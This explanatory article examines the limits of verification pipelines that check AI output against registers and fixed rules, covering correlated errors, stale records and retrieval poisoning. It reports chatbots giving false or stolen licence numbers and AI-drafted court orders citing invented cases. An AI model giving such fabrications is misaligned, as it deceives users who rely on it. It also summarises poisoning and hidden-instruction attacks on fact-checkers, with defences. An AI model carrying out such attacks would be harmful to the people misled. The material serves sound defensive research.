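# Limits of Trusted Sources and Fixed Rules in AI Verification Pipelines

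## What a verification pipeline takes on trust

A verification pipeline is a series of software steps that turns an AI system's output into checkable claims, compares them with a source or a rule, and returns a verdict. Developers add these pipelines to language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, because the models write false statements as fluently as true ones. Many pipelines rely on an authoritative source, which is a record the pipeline treats as final whether or not it is correct. Many also use deterministic rules, which are checks in code or logic that always return the same verdict for the same input.

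Checking generated text against a named source goes back at least to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, which gave human annotators guidelines for deciding whether an identified document supports a model's statement. The later automated pipelines FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, which *EAVer* (2026) uses as fixed pipelines for comparison, split a long answer into single claims and verify each one independently. In such pipelines, a language model usually compares each claim with the source, but a rule can do this when the claim concerns a field in a register.

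### One claim, from answer to verdict

Professional licences are a good example because chatbots invent them. In 2026 Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration sued Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, alleging that one character claimed a state licence and gave an invalid number. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that characters on five other websites also gave false medical licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. The Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) describes people checking such a claim by hand. They asked a therapist character for its North Carolina licence number, received "5255", used the licensing board's public look-up tool, and concluded that the claim was false.

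In an automated version of this, a homeowner asks an assistant about a roofing firm, and the assistant replies that the firm holds a valid California contractor's licence, giving the number.

The pipeline first extracts a claim, such as that a firm's licence, with a given number, is valid. A language model normally does this, following instructions like those in *LLMpedia* (2026), which require each claim to name its subject, state one thing about it and leave out opinion and hedging. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that FActScore's way of splitting text, designed for biographies, frequently produces claims that no external source could verify when applied to more general answers. Extraction can also drop details that could have been checked, which is harder to notice. If the assistant wrote "valid for roofing work" and the extractor kept only "valid", the pipeline never checks whether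 the licence covers roofing.

The pipeline next looks up the licence. California's Contractors State License Board (CSLB) lets anyone search its register by licence number, business name or the name of a person, as its *Check a Contractor License or Home Improvement Salesperson (HIS) Registration* page shows. A name may match several firms. A number leads to one record, but that record may not belong to the firm in question. The look-up may also return nothing, since the same page sometimes carries a notice that the database is down for maintenance. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations against bibliographic databases, reports that a tool flags a genuine citation as suspect when it treats a failed look-up as "no record found". *LLMpedia* separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the evidence doesn't address. A licence check needs the same separation,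 and when it finds no evidence either way it should abstain, which means declining to give a verdict and passing the case to a person or a slower check.

Then a rule compares the claim with the record. Prelien's *Public CSLB records* page gives such a rule for contractor profiles, though it doesn't mention an AI model. A contractor counts as "Verified" if the licence status is clear, the bond is active, and the contractor either has active workers' compensation insurance or has registered as exempt. Anyone can apply that rule and get the same answer, except possibly for exempt contractors, because an exemption is also listed among the conditions for "Review". For anything longer than a few fields, pipeline builders write a specification, which states precisely what an output must satisfy. Some tools, such as Amazon's automated reasoning checks, generate the logic from a written policy. The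 pipeline then returns its verdict, and the homeowner sees a green tick.

### What the tick means

A pass means the claim agrees with this record, at this time, under this rule. To conclude that the claim is true, one must assume all of the following.

- The record is right. Nobody at the board typed another firm's status into this entry.
- The record is unaltered. Nobody has changed it since, by accident or on purpose.
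- The record is current. The board hasn't suspended the licence on Monday in a database that will show it on Thursday.
- The record and the claim are about the same thing: the same firm, the same licence, the same kind of work.
- The rule expresses the real requirement. The homeowner wants to know whether this firm may lawfully do this job, and the rule tests whether a status field reads "clear".

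The fourth assumption matters in practice. The San Francisco Standard's *Fake credentials, stolen licenses* (2025) reported that chatbots were giving out the licence numbers of real therapists. In one case, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Can Drive Vulnerable People Into Psychiatric Ward, Doctors Warn*, the number belonged to a practising mental health professional. Even if the register's entry for that number were correct, untampered with and up to date, a rule that checked only for an active licence would pass the chatbot's claim. Comparing names as well would catch this, unless the chatbot also used the licence holder's name.

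Registers often disclose the other assumptions. CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail* page lists limitations to know before relying on a result. The board discloses construction-related civil judgments only if they were reported to it, it leaves out arbitrations unless the contractor fails to comply with the terms, and because of workload "there may be relevant information that has not yet been entered". A record with no complaints is therefore weaker evidence than a homeowner might suppose, though this doesn't make the register a bad source. A pipeline that records only a pass from the page loses these warnings.

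Researchers who build such checks tend to write the same limits into their instructions. The scoring prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), an evaluation pipeline for business question-answering, defines faithfulness as grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, separates whether a cited document supports a claim from whether the website behind it is trustworthy. *NewsBench* (2026) has raters judge a claim on the evidence available when the model produced the answer, so each verdict is tied to that date. The raters reserve "false" for clear contradictions and mark ambiguous or disputed claims "true" by default, so a pass means that nobody found clear evidence against the claim. That default may suit news, where experts disagree, but it would be a poor standard for licences.

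### Counting the two errors

A check can err by passing a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or by failing a right one, which is a false rejection. Much of the technical literature calls a false acceptance a "false positive", but *HALLMARK* uses "positive" to mean a flag on a suspect citation, so a false positive there is a false rejection.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes/no claims about licences, of which 1,000 are false. Suppose also that 2% of the records are wrong, independently of the model's errors, and that the rule is perfect. The check passes a claim whenever it agrees with the record. Because there are only two possible answers, a false claim agrees with the record exactly when the record is also wrong, so 2% of the 1,000 false claims, or 20, pass. A true claim fails when the record is wrong, so the check wrongly stops 2% of the 9,000 true claims, or 180. Of the 8,840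 claims that pass, about 0.2% are false, a large improvement on the 10% before the check.

Now the model copies its claims from the same records, without slips. Of the 10,000 records, 200 are still wrong, and each of these yields a false claim. The check compares each claim with the record it came from, so all 200 false claims pass.

| | Model's errors unrelated to the records | Model copies the records |
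|---|---|---|
| False claims the model makes | 1,000 | 200 |
| False claims the check accepts | 20 | 200 |
| True claims the check rejects | 180 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 200 | 200 |
| False claims among those that pass | 0.2% | 2% |

The model in the right-hand column makes a fifth as many errors and the register is no worse, yet ten times as many false claims reach the user. The total number of wrong verdicts is the same in both columns. If *q* is the share of records that are wrong and *b* is the share of questions on which the claim and the record are both wrong, then for yes/no claims, false acceptances make up *b* of all cases and false rejections make up *q* − *b*. The sum is always *q*, here 2%. If the errors are independent, *b* is the product of the two error rates, 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, which gives the 20 false acceptances in the left-hand column. If the model had learned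 from an old copy of the register and repeated half of its mistakes, *b* would be 0.01, and the check would accept 100 false claims and reject 100 true ones.

Even a careful audit of the register gives only *q* and leaves *b* unknown. An average error rate of 2% could mean 20 false acceptances or 200, depending on how often the claim and the record are wrong together.

### Where shared errors come from

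Copying answers from a source is a standard design. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that the software fetches for the question. The right-hand column of the table covers the case where an assistant fetches the CSLB page to write its answer and a pipeline then fetches the same page to check it. The check still has some use, because models misread what they fetch. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which legal AI tools with retrieval still gave fabricated or unsupported content in 17–33% of queries. But such a check can catch only misreadings, not errors in the record itself.

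The overlap can also arise earlier, in training. *Stick to What You Know* uses Wikipedia both to construct training data for its models and to check the biographies they write. An error in a Wikipedia article could then appear in both a biography and the text used to check it. *LLMpedia* guards against one source of overlap by searching for evidence with only the subject's name, so that the generated article can't bias the search towards passages that agree with it. But this doesn't help if the model learned its mistake from the pages that the search returns.

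Questions with many possible answers offer some protection, as long as the errors are unrelated. Two wrong expiry dates, for example, seldom match by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in AI training, describes a case in which researchers used a model's own most frequent answer as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the resulting verdicts were right because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. Copying removes this protection, since a copied wrong date matches its source however many dates were possible.

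The same survey includes evidence that knowing a checker's average error rate doesn't correct the errors it shares with the model. Some training methods compensate for a checker's mistakes if the researcher supplies its error rates. One of these methods worked when the mistakes were roughly random but failed when the wrong answer keys followed the model's own errors, even though it was given the true rates. This result comes from training rather than from checking finished answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the obstacle is the same as the one in the table.

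### Why not ask a second model

A second language model could check claims in place of a register and a rule. It needs no database and can read any claim in any wording, but its errors are likely to overlap with those of the first model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured this overlap on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

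Choosing models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or architecture, which favours mixing developers and architectures, but also between models that were individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging pairs of answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The tasks differ, so both findings may be right. Neither supports counting each extra model as independent evidence, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

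An outside record also supplies facts that reasoning alone can't recover, such as whether a board has suspended a licence. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) builds an experiment around this point. Models receive three earlier reports about a warehouse or a software release, with a warning that the reports may be stale or wrong. The true value is chosen at random, and the models can't see it. The verification step reads the value from the source record and writes it down, without consulting a model.

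Fixed rules also have practical advantages. The same record and the same rule give the same verdict each time. An auditor with a log of the record, the time and the version of the rule can rerun the decision and find the step that went wrong. A rejected contractor can be given a reason, such as that the status field read "suspended". Model judgments are harder to reproduce and explain. Liu and colleagues cite research in which changing only the prompt format moved models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though, since a bad rule will make the same mistake every time.

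### Layering the two

Rules and models often make different kinds of errors, which is the case for using both. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. They warn against treating this pattern as a law, because the kind of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. One learned checker in their survey accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

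*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses a common layered design in which a model rechecks whatever the rule rejects. At the MATH-500 rates, and assuming the two checkers fail independently on correct answers, this would reduce false rejections from 10.4% to about 1.7%. But the model would also recheck every wrong answer and accept a third of them, so false acceptances would rise from zero to 33.6%. Requiring both checkers to accept would keep false acceptances at zero but raise false rejections to about 25%. Adding a layer therefore trades one error for the other, and the builder has to know which is worse. For a licence, it is presumably false acceptance.

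Two layers work better when they check different things. The rule can check whether the number exists, the name matches and the status is clear, while the model handles what a rule can't, such as whether a licence class described in prose covers roofing. Layers that check the same thing add less, particularly if they tend to miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated and that passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

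If every layer reads the same register, no arrangement of layers can catch the 200 wrong records. A second register, compiled separately, might expose some of them, but the pipeline would then need a way to decide which register to trust when the two disagree.

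## Authoritative sources that are wrong or have been altered

A record can be wrong because someone made an honest mistake, an outsider planted false material in the source, or an attacker took over a genuine publisher's account or signing key. A pipeline that treats the record as final passes the false claim in all three cases. But each case needs different defences, and one that works well against planted material may do nothing about a mistake.

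### Honest mistakes

The US Social Security Administration keeps a file of deaths that banks and other government agencies consult. The agency receives about three million death reports a year and said in 2025 that less than a third of 1% of them wrongly list a living person. That could still mean close to 10,000 people a year. For each of these people, an AI pipeline that checked claims against the file would accept a false claim of death and reject a true claim that the person is alive.

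Mistakes of this kind are relatively easy to plan for. They are mostly unrelated to which questions people will ask, the agency wants to fix them, and an auditor can estimate how common they are from a random sample. In the earlier example, the 2% of records that were wrong were assumed to have errors like these.

### Planted material

An attacker needs to control only the one record that answers the targeted question. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on AI fact-checkers in which false passages made up about one in a million of the documents. If one passage in a million were planted, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. A collection can therefore pass an audit and still lead the fact-checker to the wrong answer on the targeted question every time.

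How hard it is to plant false information in a source depends on who can edit it. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names Wikipedia and vendors that aggregate other people's data as sources an attacker could use. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could insert material into widely used datasets, including snapshots of Wikipedia, for under $60. A licensing board's register is harder to alter because only staff can edit it, so an attacker would have to deceive an employee, break into the system, or take over the board's identity.

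### Genuine publishers in the wrong hands

On 9 January 2024, the official X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the commission had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds. An intruder had gained control of the phone number linked to the account and used it to reset the password. The SEC's chair corrected the post from his own account about 15 minutes later, but by then the price of bitcoin had jumped. The SEC later said that extra login protection had been off since the previous July at its staff's request.

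A pipeline that checked the claim against the SEC's account during those minutes would have passed it. Verifying the account wouldn't have exposed the error, because the account was genuine, but looking for the approval order on the SEC's website would have, because no such order existed. The commission approved the funds the next day, so a pipeline that ran the check then would have reached the right verdict without detecting the problem.

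The DigiNotar breach of 2011 shows the same failure with a signing key. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. An intruder used its systems to issue fraudulent certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531. Someone used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificates because their signatures were valid. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the certificates it could find, but did not tell the public.

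The Google certificate was discovered in late August because Chrome kept its own short list of the companies that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Neither event involved an AI model. In both, a second source that the attacker didn't control exposed the false record.

### How false evidence changes a fact-check

A fact-checking system built on RAG retrieves a few passages about a claim, and a language model then decides whether they support or refute it. For a planted passage to change the verdict, the search must retrieve it for that claim from a collection that may hold hundreds of thousands of passages or more, and the model must then give it more weight than any true passages retrieved with it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on each step, as well as attacks that reword the claim so that the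 search retrieves the wrong passages.

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues first published in 2024, drew attention to the problem. Five planted passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out, though, that researchers designing attacks in that period often assumed false passages would outnumber true ones. A fact-checker that searches news archives or medical databases normally finds true evidence as well, so it was unclear how far the earlier results applied to fact-checking.

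ADMIT tested the harder case with 100 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets, covering general knowledge (FEVER), science (SciFact), climate (Climate-FEVER) and health (HealthVer). The checker had marked half of the claims as supported and half as refuted when it used the clean collection. The researchers then added one to five false passages per claim, retrieved five or ten passages, and repeated this with 11 language models. They counted an attack as successful only if the verdict changed from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse, so a change to "not enough information" didn't count.

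The average reported success rate is 86%. That is close to the 84–90% (depending on the type of model) found when five passages were planted and the system retrieved only five. In those runs, the model may have seen no true evidence. The runs with ten retrieved passages are more informative because at least five of the passages were true. The table averages the published results over the four datasets.

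| Model doing the checking | Verdicts reversed with 1 planted passage | Verdicts reversed with 5 planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 48% | 63% |

A single false passage among ten therefore reversed between a third and a half of the verdicts. The paper describes models trained to reason step by step as the most vulnerable, but by its own averages open-source models were more vulnerable. All of these models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones. The attacker must also know which claim someone will check and be able to write to the collection. The checker saw only text, without the publisher or date that a real fact-checker would use to judge a passage.

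On some claims, the model gave the verdict the attacker wanted but hedged in its explanation, for instance by doubting the quality of the evidence. A pipeline that stores only the verdict loses these hedges, as it does the CSLB's caveats.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

Wu and colleagues tested several defences, and none fully stopped the attack. A fake-news classifier labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. Statistical measures of how natural or repetitive the text was couldn't separate false passages from true ones. Having the model judge each passage alone and take a majority vote often made the results worse, especially on SciFact. Grouping similar passages and scoring the groups worked better but solved only part of the problem. The attacker's success rate against a checker that could run its own follow-up searches rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted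 passages grew.

Qazi and colleagues report a more successful defence, though against a different attack. They planted false sentences in the evidence used to train a fact-checker and left the test evidence clean. Their results measure how badly a checker learns from contaminated material, not the share of verdicts an attacker could reverse in a running system. The two datasets were RAWFC, which has three possible verdicts, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. A language model, Gemma 3, wrote five false sentences per training claim, which made up 3.1% and 7.4% of the two collections. The checker was DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for the task.

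They measured the damage in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases of each verdict the checker finds with how often it is right when it gives that verdict. On LIAR-RAW, F1 fell from about 0.27 to 0.14, averaged over five training runs. On RAWFC, it fell much less, from about 0.57 to 0.53. The checker was already weak on LIAR-RAW before any tampering.

Their defence, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the ten that fit best with the others in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70–86% of the false sentences and recovered 73–80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW, without measurably reducing performance when the collection was clean. Since GLAD always discards half of what it retrieves, a random filter would remove about 50% of the false sentences, so the recovery in F1 is better evidence than the detection rate. An older defence, TrustRAG, recovered 47–73% of the lost F1 across the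 two datasets. Another, RAGDefender, had a reported detection rate of 94% against earlier attacks but detected only 27–38% here, and in one setting the checker did worse with it than with no defence. GLAD may also do worse against new attacks, because nobody in the study wrote false sentences designed to evade it. The researchers call that test the most pressing next step.

For registers, a small change, such as a different number or name, is more worrying. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that combines several signs of tampering and tests it on four kinds of altered text. The detector caught every document with a planted instruction to the model and none in which only a name or number had been swapped. Each run had about 15 altered documents, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%, but a low rate is to be expected because a licence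 record changed from "suspended" to "clear" looks exactly like a correct one. Finding the change requires a copy of the old record or a second source.

### Invented cases in court orders

Some wrong records now begin with a language model. In 2025 several US judges issued orders that contained cases or quotations that don't exist.

A Georgia trial judge's order refusing to reopen a divorce relied on two fictitious decisions. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. When the wife appealed and pointed out the fictitious decisions, the lawyer responded with eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges wrote that the bogus cases in the order troubled them. They suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the cases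 got there.

In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer reported made-up quotations and misstated outcomes. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the state law at issue. Wingate first described the errors as clerical. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, both judges acknowledged that AI had played a part. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

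Once such an order is on the docket, it can serve as evidence for its own mistakes. Legal databases copy it, and search engines index it. If another model later produces the same invented case, a citation checker that searches court documents for the name will find it in a judge's order. By the time Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion, shareholders suing a different company had already cited it as support, according to press reports. It is unknown whether an automated checker has yet passed an invented case because a court order mentioned it.

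The checker can avoid this trap by looking for the cited decision itself in the records of the court that supposedly issued it, and ignoring documents that merely mention it. To check a quotation, it has to compare the words with the text of the decision. This takes more work than a name search and still depends on the issuing court's records being right. Someone must separately withdraw any verdicts the pipeline has already based on a bad order.

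### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature makes it possible to detect whether a record has been altered. The publisher uses a secret key to compute the signature from the record's exact contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single character afterwards, the check fails. A pipeline that accepts only records signed by the licensing board can therefore reject forged records and genuine ones that someone edited in transit.

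The signature doesn't show that the record is true. If the Georgia judge had signed the divorce order digitally, the signature would have verified, but the two cases would still have been fictitious. The signature also doesn't show that the rightful owner was using the key, as DigiNotar's customers learned. A pipeline also has to obtain the right public key and detect promptly when the publisher cancels it.

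Provenance, the recorded origin and history of a piece of data, can include who entered a record, when, and from what document. This helps with honest mistakes because an auditor can check the original document. C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed histories to images and other files, states explicitly that checking a file's history shows whether that history is intact and belongs to the file, but that readers have to judge whether the content is true.

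The most useful application for fact-checking is probably to restrict evidence to named publishers. This would exclude many of the planted passages in ADMIT, unless one of the approved publishers accepts contributions from the public. It would also reduce coverage, because most web pages carry no signature and many true statements appear only on pages nobody has vetted.

### Public logs

A publisher with a valid key can still change a record quietly and sign the new version. Public append-only logs make such changes visible. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed partly in response to the DigiNotar breach. Laurie, Langley and Kasper described it in a 2013 specification. Certificate issuers submit each certificate to public logs, and the major browsers now reject certificates without evidence that they were logged.

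The log's operator computes a short fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint covers the whole log, then signs it. If anyone later removes or edits an old entry, the final fingerprint no longer matches. Anyone who kept an earlier signed fingerprint can ask for proof that the current log still contains every entry that fingerprint covered. The proof is short because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the log's size. For a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to show that a given entry is present.

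A log doesn't check whether its entries are true, so somebody has to read it. In September 2015 Google was monitoring the logs and found a certificate for google.com that another issuer, Symantec, had created without permission. A smaller company that wasn't monitoring them might have missed a similar certificate for its own site. Monitoring also catches a false certificate only after it has been issued. Certificate logs can typically take up to a day to add an entry, which is too slow for a pipeline that gives its verdict in seconds. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, who would find out only by comparing the versions' fingerprints.

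For a licence register, a log would show when a firm's status changed from "suspended" to "clear" and under which key, but not whether the board intended the change. The board could still notice a change it hadn't made, and a pipeline could treat very recent changes with more caution.

### Judging each document separately

A pipeline that draws on several documents can limit how much any one of them affects the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called RobustRAG. Usually, a language model answers the question once for each document, seeing only that document, and the software then combines the answers. In one version, the software counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without seeing the documents again. If nine documents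 say that the highest mountain is Everest and one planted document says Fuji, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and the software discards it.

For a yes/no verdict, combining the answers amounts to a majority vote. Suppose the attacker adds *m* false documents. Of the other documents, *a* lead the model to the right verdict, *b* lead it to the wrong one, and the rest don't address the claim. The right verdict wins, whatever the attacker writes, if *a* > *b* + *m*. For example, if one of ten documents is planted and the others give five right answers and two wrong ones, the right verdict wins because 5 > 2 + 1. If the others give only three right answers and two wrong ones, the planted document could force a tie.

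This probably explains why voting failed in ADMIT. The planted passages addressed the claim directly, while many true passages may have been only loosely related to it and added no useful votes. ADMIT also used up to five planted passages, whereas RobustRAG's main tests allow one in ten. Xiang and colleagues say that useful true passages must outnumber malicious ones, and that otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone.

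Their guarantee covers any text the attacker might write, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For each test question, the researchers work out every final answer that one planted passage could cause and check whether they are all correct. With ten passages, they could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. The figure fell to 31–38% when the model had to write a short answer to such questions, and to 26–36% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Against actual attacks, the method did much better than these minimums, cutting the attacks' success rates from over 90% to around 10%.

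Computing the guarantee requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages. A pipeline in use has neither, so it can't attach the guarantee to an individual verdict. The guarantee only describes how the method performs on a test set.

The method also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. Xiang and colleagues found little loss on short questions, apart from one drop of seven percentage points. When Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) reran it in *ReliabilityRAG*, they found a larger loss of 6 to 10 points on Natural Questions, depending on the model. The loss was larger still on longer biographies, with a quality score of 61 out of 100 against 81 for the undefended system using GPT-4o-mini. Some loss is likely because keywords leave out much of a document's content. Isolation is also poorly suited to questions that need two documents together. If one page records that a licence was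 suspended and another records that the board lifted all suspensions from that month, neither page alone gives the answer.

Shen and colleagues' own method is designed to keep more of the text. The model again answers from each document separately, but a second model marks which answers contradict each other. The software picks the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of documents the search engine ranked higher, and gives the full text of that group to the first model. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer.

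| Method | No attack | Bad document ranked first | Bad document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The newer method loses almost nothing when there is no attack, but its guarantee is weaker. It holds only with high probability and for large sets of documents, provided the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the model that looks for contradictions rarely errs. Shen and colleagues also regard a high search rank as hard to fake because search engines have fought manipulation for decades, while Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers have manipulated it before. Both positions seem reasonable for their settings. A pipeline that searches the web through a major search engine benefits from those defences, but one that searches a company's own document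 store probably doesn't.

Later methods compare documents by their numerical representations, in which similar texts are close together. Tan and colleagues form every group of a fixed size from the retrieved documents and look for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. This works only if most groups contain no planted documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two documents are planted, but only 21 if three are. The method can therefore tolerate two planted documents in ten when it uses pairs, and only one when it uses groups of three. On a set of search questions with 20% of the documents poisoned, it reached 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted documents can shift the combined representation, but not that the answer is right.

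Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *RAGSentinel* that their filter removes every planted document if fewer than half of the documents are planted and the false ones are represented far enough from the true ones. They acknowledge that not every false document will meet the second condition. A document that differs from a true one only by a digit in a licence number might well be too close to it.

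Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) needed 31–36 model calls per question for a simplified version of RobustRAG, compared with one for an undefended system. This may be acceptable for checking a medical claim but too slow for a search page.

All of these methods protect the majority view among the retrieved documents, and that view may be wrong. If nine websites have copied a firm's licence status from a mistaken register entry and one page has the board's correction, the filter will tend to remove the correction as an outlier. The methods don't apply to a single official register, because there is no other document to compare it with.

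## Records that are late, incomplete or changed before use

A record can mislead a pipeline even when nobody has made a mistake or tampered with it. In the earlier example, the licensing board suspends a roofing firm on Monday, but a clerk does not enter the suspension until Thursday. A company that resells the register can add a further delay if it updates its copy only once a month. News of a journal's retraction is often passed on late too. A record can also change between the check and the action that relies on it. If an assistant correctly finds the licence valid at noon and pays the firm's deposit at ten past, the board may have suspended the firm in between.

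A stale record was once correct but no longer matches the facts. Downloading the register more often shortens the delay between the clerk recording a change and the change reaching the downloaded copy, but it doesn't make the clerk record changes sooner. Even if both steps are fast, a check can't catch a change that happens after it.

### How many records are out of date

Suppose each fact changes at random at a rate of λ per year, and each change reaches the pipeline after a fixed delay of L years. The pipeline's records then show each fact as it stood L years ago. A record is out of date if the fact has changed since then, ignoring facts that change and change back. The probability that a fact stays the same for L years is e^(−λL), so the share of records out of date is 1 − e^(−λL).

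If 5% of licences change status each year and the delay is three months, λL is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and about 1.2% of the records are out of date. When λL is this small, the share of outdated records is almost equal to it, so halving the delay roughly halves the number of outdated records.

The overall error rate is only 1.2%, but the check is wrong about every firm whose status changed in the past three months and right about all the others. It passes a firm that lost its licence last month and fails one that has just regained it. These firms may also be checked more often, because those that have just gained a status often need to prove it.

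Real delays vary, but if they are independent of one another, the formula still holds with the average delay in place of L. A few very long delays can therefore greatly increase the share of records that are out of date. A register that records 90% of changes immediately and takes ten years to record the rest has an average delay of one year. About 4.9% of its records are out of date, roughly four times as many as with a uniform delay of three months.

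### Citizenship records in SAVE

The US government's Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE) has very long delays. SAVE is an automated record match, not an AI model. An official submits a person's details, and the software searches government databases and returns a status. The government created SAVE about 40 years ago to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter lists.

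Social Security records are a poor guide to the citizenship of people born abroad. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that several audits and analyses had found the data outdated or incomplete, especially for people who had naturalised. Nancy Altman, head of the campaign group Social Security Works, says in Common Dreams' *US Citizens 'Could Lose Their Right to Vote'* that the Social Security Administration has no reason to keep someone's immigration status current if it doesn't affect their benefits.

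US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, gave The Washington Times (2026) two common examples of citizens whom the system wrongly identifies as noncitizens. Some moved to the US as children with permanent residence and later became citizens automatically through a parent, but never updated their records. Others were born abroad as citizens and never obtained an official document of their citizenship. Either error can last for decades because nothing prompts anyone to correct it.

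The government said that by September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. Several states and counties then looked into their own lists.

- **Texas.** SAVE flagged 2,724 of 18 million voters. Counties gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed those who didn't reply, including some citizens. Texas Public Radio reports that about 20% of the 2,724 later turned out to be citizens and went back on the rolls. The true share could be higher, since a citizen who never answered the letter might not appear in that count. The state referred 117 cases for investigation of possible noncitizen voting.
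- **Texas counties.** Some counties compared their lists with driver's licence files, which hold proof of citizenship for people who registered to vote while getting a licence. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, an article by the website FactCheck.org, says that Potter County found proof for three of nine flagged voters. For Travis County it gives 11 of 97, while The Washington Times quotes the county as saying 65 of 97. Neither article explains the difference.
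- **Utah.** Driver's licence data left 71,314 voters with unclear status, and SAVE reduced this to 8,836. Staff then cleared all but 486 by checking other information. In January 2026 the state said it had confirmed one noncitizen on its rolls, who had never voted.
- **Missouri.** More than 70 county election clerks wrote that their lists were outdated and included people whom they had personally registered at naturalisation ceremonies.

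These reviews don't yield one overall error rate for SAVE, because the states used different methods and a voter whom nobody could clear isn't necessarily a noncitizen. The same FactCheck.org article says that SAVE also correctly identified many ineligible people, including some who had marked on the form that they weren't citizens but whom election staff had registered by mistake.

### Accurate checks with mostly wrong flags

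SAVE flagged fewer than one voter in 2,000, so its error rate across all voters must be very low, but most of its flags could still be wrong. For example, suppose a list of 1,000,000 people includes 200 who are ineligible. A check that catches all 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the eligible people gives the right answer for 99.9% of the list. But it also flags about 1,000 eligible people, so five flags in six are wrong.

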